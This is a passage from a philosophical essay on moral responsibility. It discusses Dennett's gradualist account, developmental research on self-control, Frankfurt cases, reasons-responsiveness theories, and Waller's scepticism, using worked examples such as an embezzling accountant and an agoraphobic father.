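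This claim is about causes, but Dennett also makes a stronger one, that treating someone as a person is "to some extent constitutive" of being a person. Late in his life he compared responsibility with money. In the abstract of a talk in CMU Humanists' *Carl Sagan Fest, featuring Daniel Dennett* (2018), he called responsibility a status that arose through cultural evolution and that people maintain, like ownership, and said it is real all the same. He added that society calls on people to control their many degrees of freedom, and that human consciousness itself is a product of this.

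Responsibility cannot depend on social acceptance as much as money does. A banknote buys bread because people accept it, whatever the paper is like, but treating an ivy or a newborn as responsible would not make it so. Dennett's conditions require the child to do something in return for being treated as responsible. The most plausible reading is that a society decides which abilities to require and what follows from having them, while whether a child has those abilities is a fact about the child.

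Early childhood still poses a difficulty for Dennett. If the five-year-old could not yet have remembered the rabbit, by his own standard she does not deserve the reproach, and her parents can justify it only as a way to help her remember next time. Dennett criticised Harris for justifying the blame of adults in that way. At fifteen she may deserve the same reproach from them, because by then she could have remembered. Her parents' justification has then changed, though they may notice no difference in what they are doing.

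In the 1976 essay, Dennett admitted that nobody could say where that happens. He thought that personhood was an ideal which human beings only approximate, and that any "passing grade" would be arbitrary. Serious wrongdoing, he thought, made the problem worse. On his account a person must, among other things, deal justly with others, so evidence that a man knowingly and freely did wrong is also a reason to doubt that he is fully a person. If asked what could settle such doubts, he wrote, "the answer is: nothing". Dennett later wrote much more confidently of a threshold that almost everybody crosses. That view is easier to live with, but he needs some reason for putting the threshold within the reach of ordinary adults. The most obvious reason is that a society could not work if it were much higher.

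### What developmental studies measure

Psychologists have measured some of the abilities in Dennett's account. Grace Icenogle and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, studied 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. They compared cognitive capacity, which supports logical thinking, with psychosocial maturity, which includes the ability to restrain oneself in exciting, upsetting or risky situations. Cognitive capacity reached adult levels at about 16, but psychosocial maturity did not until after 18. The researchers call this difference a "maturity gap".

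In *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood*, Brenden Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2023) combined four datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35. They studied executive functions, the mental skills people use to hold a plan in mind or stop an automatic response. These skills improved rapidly between ages 10 and 15 and settled at adult levels between 18 and 20.

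Both studies fit Dennett's view that self-control grows by degrees. The maturity gap shows that the parts of self-control develop at different rates. A sixteen-year-old boy may be able to explain as well as his father why nobody should ride with a drunk driver, and still get in the car when his friends are laughing at him from the back seat. Learning to give reasons is therefore only part of learning to act on them, and a parent who judges a teenager's self-control by how well he argues will probably overestimate it.

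The findings are averages, and some sixteen-year-olds restrain themselves better than some thirty-year-olds. Icenogle and her colleagues also compared people of different ages rather than following the same people as they grew up. More importantly for Dennett, such comparisons do not show why self-control improves. He attributes this improvement mainly to conversation, training and other people's expectations, but the brain is also maturing over the same years. To test his claim that treating children as responsible helps make them responsible, researchers would have to compare children who differed only in how much responsibility adults gave them.

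Measurements of this kind cannot show how much self-control a person needs to be responsible. A researcher who reports that people reach adult levels at a certain age has used adults as the standard and has not shown that adults deserve blame, so Caruso could accept every figure in both studies. The figures are more useful to people who already agree that responsibility depends on ability but disagree about how much to expect of a fourteen-year-old. Icenogle and her colleagues use theirs this way, to argue that the law may reasonably set different ages for different purposes.

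### Keeping autonomy and losing it

Adults can lose their autonomy. In his 2019 lecture, Dennett calls it a powerful but "vulnerable" ability. He thought people had a duty to look after it, and since it is vulnerable, that duty lasts as long as they have it. The brother who learned to keep his promises could lose the habit after a bereavement or a few years of heavy drinking, and have to rebuild it.

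The brother would be foolish to refuse help in keeping his promise. In the *Dædalus* essay, Dennett asks why it should matter that people do all their self-improvement "the old-fashioned way". Civilised life is full of signposts and reminders that make decisions easier for imperfect people, and he observes that we rely on the aids we find valuable but tend to begrudge other people theirs. A diary is such an aid, and so is a friend who telephones on Thursday evening. If the brother keeps his promise because of a call he arranged, he is still controlling himself.

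In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Dennett describes old people who move from their homes into hospital and suddenly seem demented, unable to dress or feed themselves. They can often manage quite well if they go back home. Over the years they have filled their homes with familiar landmarks that remind them what to do and where things are. Dennett concludes that taking them away from home separates them from large parts of their minds.

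If he is right, an old woman's self-control depends partly on where she is. Her daughter may find her helpless on a hospital ward and, a week later, sensible in her own kitchen. The daughter would be wrong to conclude from the hospital visit alone that her mother can no longer run her life. Taking decisions away from her too early could also do harm, because if people learn self-control by exercising it, they may lose it sooner when others stop expecting it of them.

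Some losses are permanent, however, and no change to her surroundings will restore the judgement of someone with advanced dementia. On Dennett's account, she gradually ceases to be responsible as she loses the abilities that gradually made her so. Adults can prepare for this as they do for other weaknesses. A man of seventy might ask his daughter to take his car keys once she thinks he is no longer safe to drive, knowing that he will probably argue with her then.

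### Whose work is it?

Carers, teachers and friends do so much to form an adult that the child may seem to play no active part. Jerry Coyne objects in *Short take on a book* (Why Evolution Is True, 2021) that upbringing and circumstance, not choice, determine who joins the "Moral Agents Club". Dennett accepts that luck is involved and agrees that it takes a village to raise a child.

But Dennett thinks credit can be shared between a person and others. Some drunk-driving laws make a bartender or party host partly responsible for the damage a guest does on the way home, without clearing the guest. Dennett argues that if people can be partly responsible for influencing others, they can be partly responsible for influencing themselves. He applies this to Harris, who presumably accepts that he wrote his own book and deserves thanks for its virtues and criticism for its faults. Dennett sees no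 reason to deny Harris some credit for his character too, since it is partly the product of his earlier efforts. Harris can take partial credit for maintaining and improving his abilities, though not for a lucky birth or a normal moral education.

The objection is harder to meet if it concerns control instead of credit. Parents, unlike the remote past, have goals for their child and get feedback about him. They want him to be honest, watch what he does, and correct him when he lies, so by Dennett's definition they control him to a considerable extent when he is small. Dennett's account therefore requires them to hand that control over to him, because a man whose father still decides what he thinks at thirty is not autonomous, however well he behaves.

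Even when parents do let go, the son keeps many of the desires they gave him. Several philosophers have looked for tendencies a child had before society influenced him, in order to separate his own desires from those others taught him. *Freedom and Influence in Formative Education* argues that this fails. A desire is a person's own if he can exercise first-person authority over it, which means roughly that he can speak for it himself and does not have to discover it in himself as an observer would. Desires that came from his education can pass this test. The son may have learned honesty from his mother and now be able to say why he values it, what he has lost by it and when he would tell a lie.

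In *Elbow Room* Dennett compared people with manufacturers. A manufacturer whose soup poisons his customers is to blame. He may get his suppliers to share the liability, but he cannot pass all of it on to them, because he put the soup on sale. People likewise make themselves, with materials from many suppliers, and let the result loose on others. The comparison has an obvious weakness, because the manufacturer was a competent adult before he made any soup, but nobody is one before making himself.

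Dennett's gradual account partly answers this objection. At twenty the brother could already understand his friend's complaint and think about what to do. He used these abilities to change himself over the next ten years, so he didn't have to make himself from nothing. He can claim a share of the credit for how he changed, but not for who he was at twenty. His friend can claim a share too, since he might never have started if she had kept quiet.

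## What it is to respond to reasons

The brother began to change because he saw that his friend's complaint counted against his behavior. Dennett's claim that ordinary adults can act freely depends on this capacity to respond to reasons, so we need to know what the capacity is and how much of it a person must have to act freely.

In *Elbow Room*, Dennett uses a digger wasp to illustrate a failure to respond to reasons. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in to check the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is in the burrow, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In the story Dennett retells, an experimenter did this forty times and the wasp never took the cricket straight in. Some real wasps give up checking after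 a few rounds. There is a good reason to check a burrow, so the routine looks like sensible caution, but the wasp in the story goes on checking when the reason no longer applies.

Dennett also contrasts a bridge player with a doll that always plays its highest card. If each plays the ace of hearts and wins the trick, nobody watching that trick could tell them apart. But if the player's partner had already been certain to win it, the player would have kept her ace and played a low heart, while the doll would have wasted the ace. So a single act does not show whether someone responds to reasons; we also need to know what they would have done if the reasons had been different.

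Dennett does not expect anyone to notice every reason. People have their own wasp-like routines, such as going back to check a door they have just locked, and he thinks any finite creature will have some. Unlike the wasp, a person can notice many of these routines and stop.

### Dennett's six conditions

In his 2017 reply to Pereboom, Dennett made responding to reasons one of six conditions for being a morally competent agent. They differ from the six conditions for being a person in his 1976 essay. A competent agent:

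1. is well informed;
2. has desires in roughly good order;
3. is moved by reasons;
4. is not under another agent's control;
5. can be punished;
6. could have done otherwise.

The fifth condition requires a kind of vulnerability. Dennett explains that humans have it, but robots would lack it if their makers could back up their memories and repair their bodies indefinitely. Superman would not qualify either, unless someone had kryptonite. Such beings might understand reasons well, but nobody could punish them for ignoring one. The sixth condition, as Dennett interprets it, requires only the degrees of freedom that the first four already presuppose.

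Pereboom had challenged Dennett to identify a principled difference between agents who are responsible and agents who are not. Dennett rejects the demand for a sharp line because all six conditions come in degrees. He points out that no principled difference separates any mother from her offspring in the line of descent from reptiles to mammals, yet mammals are definitely not reptiles.

This is a fair reply to someone who thinks that vague boundaries make a distinction unreal. But Dennett's third condition doesn't specify what being moved by reasons involves, whereas a biologist can list the features that mammals have. The brother ignored a good reason on Friday. Whether he was still the kind of person whom reasons move depends on which other reasons he would have noticed and which he would have acted on. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the most precise answer to this question in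 *Responsibility and Control* (1998), starting from a different kind of example.

### Frankfurt cases

In 1969 Harry Frankfurt used a thought experiment to try to refute the common assumption that nobody is responsible for an act they could not have avoided. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* (2022) gives a typical version. A student called Jones is wondering whether to cheat in an exam. Black, a neuroscientist, wants him to cheat and has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain. If Jones shows any inclination not to cheat, Black will use the chip to make him decide to cheat. But Jones decides to cheat for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems as much to blame as if Black had never existed.

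The philosopher Carolina Sartorio explains why Frankfurt cases are persuasive in an interview with Marshall, *An Actual Sequence View of Freedom*. When a robber demands money at gunpoint, the threat both removes the victim's alternatives and drives her to hand it over, so her lack of alternatives can easily seem to be what excuses her. In Jones's case, the chip removes the alternatives but plays no part in producing the act. If he is still to blame, the robber's victim must be excused because of how her act came about. Frankfurt cases therefore shift attention from what else a person could have done to the process that actually led to the act.

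One objection is that Jones did have an alternative, because he could have shown the inclination that Black was waiting for. Fischer calls such possibilities "flickers of freedom" and thinks they are too slight to make anyone responsible. William Rowe accused him of winning the argument by defining which alternatives count. Fischer (2006) replies in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* by imagining a man who has no alternatives and supposing that this is why he is not responsible. He then adds the possibility that the man might blush involuntarily, and that a neurosurgeon would then step in. It is hard to believe that being able to blush could make the man responsible.

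Robert Kane and other incompatibilists have a more serious objection. Black needs an early sign of what Jones is going to decide. If the sign guarantees the decision, something already determines what Jones will do, and an incompatibilist will deny that he is responsible. If it doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones can still change his mind after Black has missed his chance to intervene. Frankfurt's defenders have designed more elaborate cases to avoid this dilemma, but Fischer admits he has no decisive argument. The cases probably persuade people who have not already decided that responsibility and determinism conflict, and leave many committed incompatibilists unconvinced.

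In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) uses two drivers to distinguish two kinds of control. The first turns her car to the right and could have turned it to the left. The second also steers to the right, but because of a fault she doesn't know about, her car would have gone right even if she had tried to go left. Both have what Fischer calls *guidance control*, because each guides her car to the right rather than jerking the wheel during a sneeze. Only the first also has *regulative control*, the power to guide the car somewhere else. Fischer holds that responsibility requires only guidance control, so he can leave open whether determinism would deprive people of regulative control.

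An attraction of this position, which Fischer calls *semicompatibilism*, is that our standing as responsible agents does not "hang on a thread". On this view, whether anyone has ever deserved blame does not depend on what physicists discover. Fischer would not change his mind about responsibility if the laws of nature turned out to fix each event with 99 per cent probability instead of 100, or the reverse.

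Dennett supports his view with an example in which a space pirate will destroy the world unless someone correctly answers three yes-or-no questions, on topics such as dugongs and proteins. She must answer with buttons or foot pedals, and a random quantum event after each question determines which. Nobody could have predicted her movements, but Dennett argues that she saves the world through her knowledge and deserves the credit. Chance affects only how she gives her answers, which still depend on the facts.

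### Seeing a reason and acting on it

Fischer and Ravizza needed to say which processes give an agent guidance control. They call the process behind an act its *mechanism*, by which Fischer means little more than the way the act came about. Jones's mechanism is ordinary deliberation. To test it, we imagine Jones deliberating in the same way in other situations and ask how he would respond to the reasons there. The test excludes Black's chip, because an act caused by the chip would come from a different mechanism.

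The most demanding standard they considered is *strong* responsiveness. A mechanism meets it if, given sufficient reason to act otherwise, the agent would recognise that reason, then choose and act accordingly. This standard is too high because it would excuse almost everyone who knowingly does wrong. The brother had sufficient reason to go to the hospital but stayed at home. If that failure alone showed that he lacked the capacity required for blame, nobody could be blameworthy for ignoring a good reason.

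A mechanism is *weakly* responsive if, in at least one possible situation, the agent would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and would act on it. This standard is too low. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes a shoplifter who meets it, though most people would hesitate to hold him responsible on that basis. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of "strange patterns". A thief who would stop only if the shopkeeper were humming, and who would take the humming as a sufficient reason to stop, would be weakly responsive but would have a poor grasp of reasons.

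They solved this by setting different standards for two abilities. *Receptivity* is the ability to recognise reasons, and *reactivity* is the ability to choose and act on those reasons. As Todd and Tognazzini (2008) explain in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, *moderate* responsiveness requires the agent to be regularly receptive to reasons, including some moral ones, but only weakly reactive to them.

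Regular receptivity requires that the reasons someone would recognise form a pattern that other people can understand. Todd and Tognazzini give the example of a person who pays $50 for a concert ticket. She would recognise a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it, but not a price of $6 million. Unless she can explain the difference, they argue, we should conclude that she is not responsible for buying the ticket. Weak reactivity requires only one possible situation in which the person would see a sufficient reason to act otherwise and would act on it.

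On their view, an agent has guidance control of an act if the act comes from a mechanism that is the agent's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. A mechanism becomes the agent's own through a process of taking responsibility for it.

### An accountant and five reasons to stop

Ruth is an accountant who transfers £2,000 a month from a housing charity's account to her own and spends it on holidays. She already has sufficient reason to stop, because the money belongs to the charity. To find out how responsive she is, imagine that on the day of one theft she also had one of these reasons:

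1. An auditor was coming next month.
2. An auditor was coming the next morning.
3. Her employer had offered to lend her the money without interest.
4. A junior colleague was going to get the blame.
5. The charity would have to close a shelter that week.

Suppose that each would be a sufficient reason to stop, that she would be deliberating in her usual way each time, and that no other reasons would affect the result. Different patterns of response would then count as different grades:

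| Reasons Ruth would recognise | Reasons she would act on | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| All five, and that the money isn't hers | All of them | Strong, but then she would not be stealing |
| All five | Only 2 | Moderate |
| Only 1 | Only 1 | Weak, because the pattern makes no sense |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | Weak, because she sees no moral reasons |
| All five | None | Receptive but not reactive, so not even weak |

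The moderately responsive Ruth is an ordinary thief. She knows that closing a shelter would be terrible, but only the fear of being caught the next morning would stop her. Fischer and Ravizza consider her responsible, and most people would agree.

Fischer and Ravizza's verdict on the Ruth who recognises only the first three reasons is more controversial. She plans carefully and thinks about auditors and interest rates as well as anyone, but has no idea why a closed shelter should matter to her. On their account, she is not responsible for the theft, yet some people would consider her the worst of the five. Those people may be judging what her conduct shows about her rather than whether she could fairly have been expected to behave better.

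Fischer and Ravizza ask so little of reactivity because people often see what they should do and fail to do it. If Ruth had to be likely to act on most of the reasons she recognised to be responsible, she could escape blame by being greedy enough. They also justify this by holding that reactivity is "all of a piece", so a mechanism that can react to one reason to act otherwise can react to any of them. On their view, if Ruth would stop for an auditor, she is able to stop for the shelter too, even though she doesn't.

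### The agoraphobic who would leave only for a fire

Alfred Mele, an American philosopher, tested this claim with the case of Fred, whose agoraphobia is so severe that he has not left his house in ten years. His family has tried to persuade him and offered him many incentives, but he stays home even when his daughter gets married. Fred is more afraid of fire than of going out, and if his house were on fire that day, he would leave and go to the wedding. He sees plenty of reasons to go out and would act on one of them, so he is moderately responsive. If being able to act on one reason to go out means being able to act on any of them, he is able to go to the wedding without a fire.

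Few people would believe this. Someone running from a bull may reach a speed she could never reach in a race, even for a large prize. Similarly, Fred's escape from a fire would show that terror can get him through the door, but it would be poor evidence that love for his daughter can.

In *Replies* (2000), Fischer and Ravizza accept that Fred is responsible for staying at home but deny that this makes him blameworthy. Being responsible, as they use the term, makes him a candidate for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, but whether anyone should have those attitudes towards him is a further question. They also want to distinguish Fred, whose urge to stay in is very strong but could be overcome, from someone with a truly irresistible urge and from someone whose brain a manipulator is controlling.

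The difference is real, but Fischer and Ravizza mark it by separating responsibility from blame, which leaves the conditions for blame to another theory. The sister wants to know whether her brother deserves her reproach, and learning that he is responsible in Fred's sense would not tell her. Fischer and Ravizza accept this limit, and suggest that the other theory could take into account how drastic an incentive a person needs.

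Fischer later became more willing to change the definition. In 2006 he said he was not sure what to say about Fred, but was open to a stricter test using "spheres of responsiveness", under which reacting only to remote and extreme reasons would not be enough. By 2010 he was prepared, if necessary, to do without the claim that reactivity is all of a piece. He noted that a "disconcerting cohort" of philosophers had found the claim hard to accept.

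A stricter test is hard to draw up because Ruth's pattern of response is very like Fred's. She would stop for an auditor the next morning but for nothing else on the list, and he would leave for a fire but for nothing his family could offer. A test that required people to react to more reasons than this would excuse them both. Yet Fred presumably wants to go to his daughter's wedding and cannot bring himself to, while Ruth has never tried to stop stealing. A list of the reasons each would act on does not show whether they are unable or unwilling to act on the others.

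Todd and Tognazzini find a similar weakness in the standard for receptivity. They imagine a man called Tony who slaps someone to amuse a friend. Tony can see that causing pain is a reason not to slap Jessica, Brian or anyone else, but somehow he cannot see that it is a reason not to slap this person. If Fischer and Ravizza treat his overall pattern of recognizing reasons as understandable, they must hold him responsible for ignoring a reason he could not see. If they do not, they must also excuse him if he slaps Jessica, even though he knows why he shouldn't.

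One might deny that someone as peculiar as Tony is possible. Suppose a friend breaks a promise to Jim and admits he was wrong, then breaks one to Jill and says he cannot see why it mattered. Most people would think he was being obstinate. For this reason, Todd and Tognazzini find it plausible that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise the others. But the problem returns when they imagine a Tony who recognises every type of reason except those given by anyone's pain. They conclude that an agent must also be able to recognise the particular reason he ignored.

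### Persons, causes and opportunities

Michael McKenna, another American philosopher, thinks we should ask whether the person responds to reasons, not whether a mechanism does. Fischer and Ravizza had turned to mechanisms because of Frankfurt cases. With the chip in his brain, Jones cannot act on a reason not to cheat, because Black would stop him, but his ordinary deliberation is as responsive to reasons as ever. However, it is hard to decide when someone is using the same mechanism. If an auditor's visit frightened Ruth into stopping, it is unclear whether she would still be deliberating in her usual way. Fischer relies on our intuitions about clear cases. McKenna instead looks at what a person can do with his or her own resources, leaving aside an intervener who never acts. He has also argued that weak reactivity is too weak a requirement.

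It is more natural to say that Ruth sees a reason than that her mechanism does. McKenna's approach also lets us consider everything we know about Fred, including his ten years indoors, without first deciding which mechanism was at work. But we still have to say how wide a range of reasons a person must respond to, and the cases of Ruth and Fred made that hard to do.

Sartorio objects to a different part of the theory. She asks why a theory inspired by Frankfurt cases should depend on what people would do in situations that never arise, if those cases show that only the actual causes of an act matter. She compares two men who each shoot an enemy out of revenge. Frank would not have fired if he had learned that his enemy had five children to support, while Insensitive Frank would have fired anyway. Fischer and Ravizza can treat the two men differently, but if the same desires and beliefs led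 both to shoot, the difference between them doesn't seem to be part of what actually happened.

Sartorio's solution is to include *absences* of reasons among the causes. In Marshall's interview, she describes someone with an irresistible compulsion to eat an apple every hour. A strong desire explains most of what he does. An ordinary person with a sudden urge for an apple eats it partly because of the urge, but also because she doesn't expect a stomachache and nobody else badly wants the apple, even if she hasn't thought about either. In the same way, Frank shot partly because he knew of no dependent children, but their absence made no difference to Insensitive Frank. Ruth stole partly because no auditor was due the next day, whereas a compulsive thief might have stolen even with an auditor standing behind her.

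The idea captures how people constantly take account of things without thinking about them, which is an important part of ordinary freedom. However, it also allows a great many causes. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* points out that someone who stays at home for the weekend does so in the absence of interesting films, and of violent intruders driving him out. Sartorio would need a way to tell which absences are relevant. She can require the reasons and absences behind a free act to form an understandable pattern, but then her test comes closer to Fischer and Ravizza's.

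The same paper defends the older approach with an idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that we explain an event by giving information about its causal history. A glass that falls without breaking illustrates the problem, because its fragility does not seem to explain why it stayed whole. But we can learn something about how Frank actually came to shoot from what he would have done if he had known of five children. If that is right, a theory of responsiveness can use imagined situations as evidence about actual causes, and Frankfurt cases give no reason to abandon it.

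David Brink and Dana Nelkin approach the subject through the excuses that criminal law recognises. In *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* (2013), they argue that blame and punishment presuppose a *fair opportunity* to avoid wrongdoing. This requires *normative competence*, which consists of a cognitive capacity to recognise reasons and a volitional capacity to act on them. It also requires *situational control*, which means that circumstances give the person a fair chance to use these capacities. If a gang threatened to kill Ruth's son unless she emptied the charity's account, she might recognise and weigh reasons as well as before. Her situation would still excuse her, though nothing was wrong with her capacities.

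Brink and Nelkin treat the cognitive and volitional capacities as equally important, so their verdict on Fred is simple. He knows that he should go to the wedding, but a severe phobia has damaged his ability to act on that knowledge. They also ask the right question about him, which is whether it would be fair to expect him to go. They do not give a formula for how much volitional capacity is enough. A judge who applied their approach to Ruth and Fred would still need evidence of how hard each of them found it to act differently, and could not simply count the reasons that would have moved them.

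They can also explain the disagreement about the Ruth who sees no moral reasons by distinguishing *attributability* from *accountability*. Her theft is attributable to her if it reflects the quality of her will, and the people she robs may well have hard feelings towards her. But she is accountable only if she had a fair opportunity to do better. If she cannot understand why a shelter matters, resentment may be inappropriate even though her indifference is attributable to her.

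Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, argues that Brink's version of the theory cannot account for the moral relevance of ignorance of wrongdoing. A trainee might join a firm where everybody bills clients for hours they did not work. She is intelligent and self-controlled, nobody threatens her, and she could have worked out that the practice is dishonest. Yet if she sincerely believes it is normal and harmless, she seems less to blame than a colleague who knows better. Brink might reply that her surroundings gave her less of an opportunity, but they did not take away her ability to think about what she was doing. Dennett's requirement that an agent be well informed addresses her case more directly.

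### Wolf and the right reasons

So far, responding to reasons has meant responding to enough of them in an intelligible way. In *Freedom within Reason* (1990), the American philosopher Susan Wolf makes the stronger demand that a responsible person be able to do the right thing for the right reasons. Fischer and Ravizza (1992) explain in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason* how she reaches this view by rejecting two others.

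On the Real Self View, people are responsible when they govern their acts by their own values. Wolf thinks this condition is too weak, because a severe mental illness or a terrible childhood may leave someone able to act on settled values but unable to see what is wrong with them. The Autonomy View adds that nothing outside the self may determine what the self is like. Wolf doubts that anyone could meet this requirement. She also argues that a fully autonomous agent would need the power to act against every reason there was, and asks why anyone would want that. The brother, for example, has no use for an ability to leave his father in hospital for no reason.

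Wolf's *Reason View* lies between them. It ties freedom to what is actually true and good, and so produces an unusual asymmetry between praise and blame. Someone who does the right thing for the right reasons can deserve praise even if she could not have done otherwise, but someone who does wrong deserves blame only if he could have done right. A woman who sees a child drowning may be unable to walk past, and her rescue seems no less praiseworthy for that. But if a man could not help leaving the child in the water, blaming him seems unfair.

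Fischer and Ravizza think the asymmetry disappears once we consider more examples, and Frankfurt cases show why. Jones did wrong and could not have done otherwise, yet he seems to be to blame. Wolf could answer that she means a psychological ability. Black's chip would have prevented Jones from acting honestly, but unless it intervened, his ability to see why cheating was wrong and to be moved by that was intact. If Wolf requires only that ability, Jones has it, and the case doesn't refute her view. But her view is then closer to that of Fischer and Ravizza, who also look at Jones's own deliberation and ignore the chip.

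Wolf's standard for the reasons is still distinctive. Fischer and Ravizza require a person to recognise some moral reasons, whereas Wolf requires an ability to recognise the ones that are actually good, so she must hold that some values are better than others. She adds that reason often permits several courses of action, so being able to get things right does not mean being able to find a single correct answer. She also does not expect a responsible person to see every reason. She thinks people need only enough freedom for the purposes at hand, so her threshold is as approximate as Dennett's.

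### Where Dennett agrees and disagrees

Fischer cites Dennett as an ally, since both deny that responsibility requires a power to act differently with the past exactly as it was. But Dennett still wants to say that a responsible person "could have done otherwise", in the sense his golf and chess examples illustrate. Fischer grants incompatibilists their meaning of the phrase and argues that responsibility doesn't require the ability to do otherwise. They would agree that the brother was responsible, since he faced no intervener and could respond to the reasons for going to the hospital.

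They might disagree about Jones. By the definition in *Elbow Room*, Black controls Jones, because he has a goal for Jones, watches what Jones does and can push him back on course. Dennett's fourth condition would then excuse Jones, although Black never intervenes. Dennett's best way to avoid this result is to distinguish having control over someone from exercising it. Fischer makes a similar distinction when he says that the driver with the faulty steering controls her car without having control over where it goes.

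Dennett is closer to McKenna on whether to assess mechanisms or people. He objects to treating events in the brain as outside the person who decides, and has warned since 1984 that "if you make yourself really small, you can externalize virtually everything". The processes that make Ruth steal are parts of Ruth. He would be less sympathetic to Sartorio's attempt to do without imagined situations, because he thinks only varied conditions can reveal an ability.

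Dennett shares Brink and Nelkin's interest in fairness. In his 2017 reply, he concedes that it would be unfair to demand responsible conduct from young children, but asks why it should be unfair to oblige competent adults to take responsibility in return for the freedom that a working society gives them. He disagrees with Brink and Nelkin about what makes people responsible. They hold that people are responsible independently of our reactions, and that resentment is at most evidence of responsibility. Dennett calls the class of moral agents a "socially constructed category" and requires that its members be punishable, a requirement their theory lacks.

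Dennett agrees with Wolf that a good person may be unable to do wrong and still deserve credit. In *Elbow Room* he cites Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said "Here I stand, I can do no other" and was certainly not trying to avoid responsibility. Dennett adds that nobody could get him to torture an innocent person for a thousand dollars, and he does not regard this as a gap in his freedom. Unlike Wolf, however, he does not include the True and the Good in his conditions. To decide whether Ruth is to blame, Wolf would ask whether she could see what was wrong with stealing and refrain for that reason. Dennett would also ask how well informed she was, how she handled money on other occasions and whether anyone was controlling her, and he would expect the answers to come in degrees.

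## Does a general capacity make a particular choice free?

Dennett would judge Ruth partly by how she handled money on other occasions, but the charity's complaint is about this one. People can have an ability and still fail to use it at a particular moment. *Dispositional Abilities* (Whittle, 2010) gives the example of Sally, who can sing but freezes whenever her aunt is present. Sally has the *general ability* to sing, because she can do it in a wide range of situations, but she lacks the *specific ability* when her aunt is in the room, because she cannot do it there and then. Few people would blame her for not singing at her aunt's birthday party.

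Responding to reasons is also a general ability. The brother had it on Friday but still stayed at home. If something outside his control kept him from using it, as the aunt's presence keeps Sally from singing, the promises he kept in other weeks do not show that he is to blame for breaking this one.

### Ann and Barbara

Waller's case of Ann and Barbara, both competent adults, depends on this gap. Each has promised to help a friend move house but is tempted to spend the weekend at the beach. Ann thinks about it briefly and goes to the beach, while Barbara thinks for longer and keeps her promise. Waller adds that if Ann had thought for longer, she would have remembered the facts that moved Barbara and would have kept her promise too.

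Waller wants to know why Ann stopped. He assumes that human choices have natural causes like everything else, so her stopping must have a cause too. In Clark, Dennett and Waller's *Exchange on Waller's "Against Moral Responsibility"* (2012), he mentions causes that make one person a "cognitive miser", who thinks no more than she has to, and another a "chronic cognizer", who can hardly stop thinking. Ann did not choose to be a miser. Waller concludes that, given her character and her situation, she could not have made the better choice, so it is unfair to blame her.

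Waller does not think anything is wrong with Ann. The choice was her own, and he would not stop her making others or treat her as incompetent. He explains this view in a later book, quoted by Caruso (2016) in *Moral Responsibility and the Strike Back Emotion*. Sceptics, he says, reject the rule that minimally competent people are responsible. They do not stretch the ordinary excuses to cover everybody, since that would imply that everybody is deeply flawed.

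Waller calls Dennett's defence of that rule the *plateau argument*. It holds that once people reach a certain level of competence, they are all morally responsible, and their remaining differences no longer count. Dennett accepts the description. In his 2012 review of Waller's book, *Dennett Review of "Against Moral Responsibility"*, he calls the plateau artificial and somewhat arbitrary, and says that "we don't waste effort examining differences" among those who reach it. In his view, they were lucky to reach it and are responsible from then on. He can still hold that competence comes in degrees, just as a school can give marks out of a hundred and have a pass mark. Waller objects that the rule amounts to "no questions asked, no inquiries allowed".

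In a passage quoted in *transcendental freedom and empiricism* (2012), a blog post about Waller's work, Dennett considers an important decision for a while and then stops deliberating by telling himself, "That's enough." Waller thought Dennett was relying here on a kind of choice that is hard to fit into a world of natural causes. This seems unfair to Dennett, because nobody can consider everything, and an ordinary cause can make a person stop. But if so, ordinary causes made Ann stop too soon, and she did not choose them either.

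Lemos (2017), in *A Libertarian Response to Dennett and Harris on Free Will*, agrees with Waller about Ann but is a libertarian rather than a sceptic. He thinks no compatibilist can explain why blaming her is fair, which leaves scepticism and libertarianism. On his view, people deserve blame only if some of their choices were undetermined and helped to make them who they are. He admits there isn't enough evidence that anyone makes such choices, but thinks we have moral and practical reasons to live as if people do.

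This helps Ann little. Her friend would be blaming her based on something nobody knows to be true. There is also the familiar objection that if her choice was undetermined, she would not have settled which way it went. Lemos answers that either choice would have come from her own effort. Dennett replies that the outcome would have depended on a coin flip as well as her effort.

### The coin flip

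Dennett also defends Ann by pointing out that a coin flip may be all that separates her from an equally able Barbara. He explains that decision-makers often need such random steps because they have too little information to choose between two options. Philosophers illustrate this with Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves between two piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. A random nudge would save it. Dennett thinks it makes no difference whether the nudge comes from a quantum event or from a deterministic process that only looks random.

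Dennett concludes that nobody should pity Ann, but also that she has nothing to regret, except that one of her choices "went sour in a way beyond her control". This is odd, because he wants to hold her responsible. Her friend, alone with the boxes on Saturday, would think Ann had plenty to regret. And if the bad choice was beyond her control, that is a major concession to Waller.

The coin-flip case also differs from Waller's because Waller's Ann stopped early for a reason, perhaps that she thinks as little as possible. Dennett allows that a close look at Ann's brain might show that she reasons less well than Barbara. If she does, we blame her for failing at something Barbara found easier, and if their brains are equally good, we blame her for how a coin landed. Waller would call the blame unfair in either case.

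Dennett could reply that Ann's friend blames Ann for breaking a promise that Ann was able to keep, and would blame her even if Barbara had never existed. Explaining why Ann did worse than Barbara does not automatically excuse what Ann did. This is a good reply to anyone who infers unfairness from the comparison alone, but it does not answer Waller's claim that Ann could not have done better. He would make that claim even if Ann were the only person in the story.

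Dennett also answers that society expects people to reduce the part that bad luck plays in their conduct, for other people's sake as well as their own. He says that people who don't bother are like reckless drivers, and that we rightly condemn them. Ann might have made it a rule to sleep on any decision to break a promise. If she had no such rule, her fault was to leave her friend's weekend to chance. But if Barbara's mind works in the same way, she left it to chance too, like a driver who runs a red light and happens to hit nobody. So this answer can justify blaming Ann, but only by giving up the claim that Barbara deserves praise.

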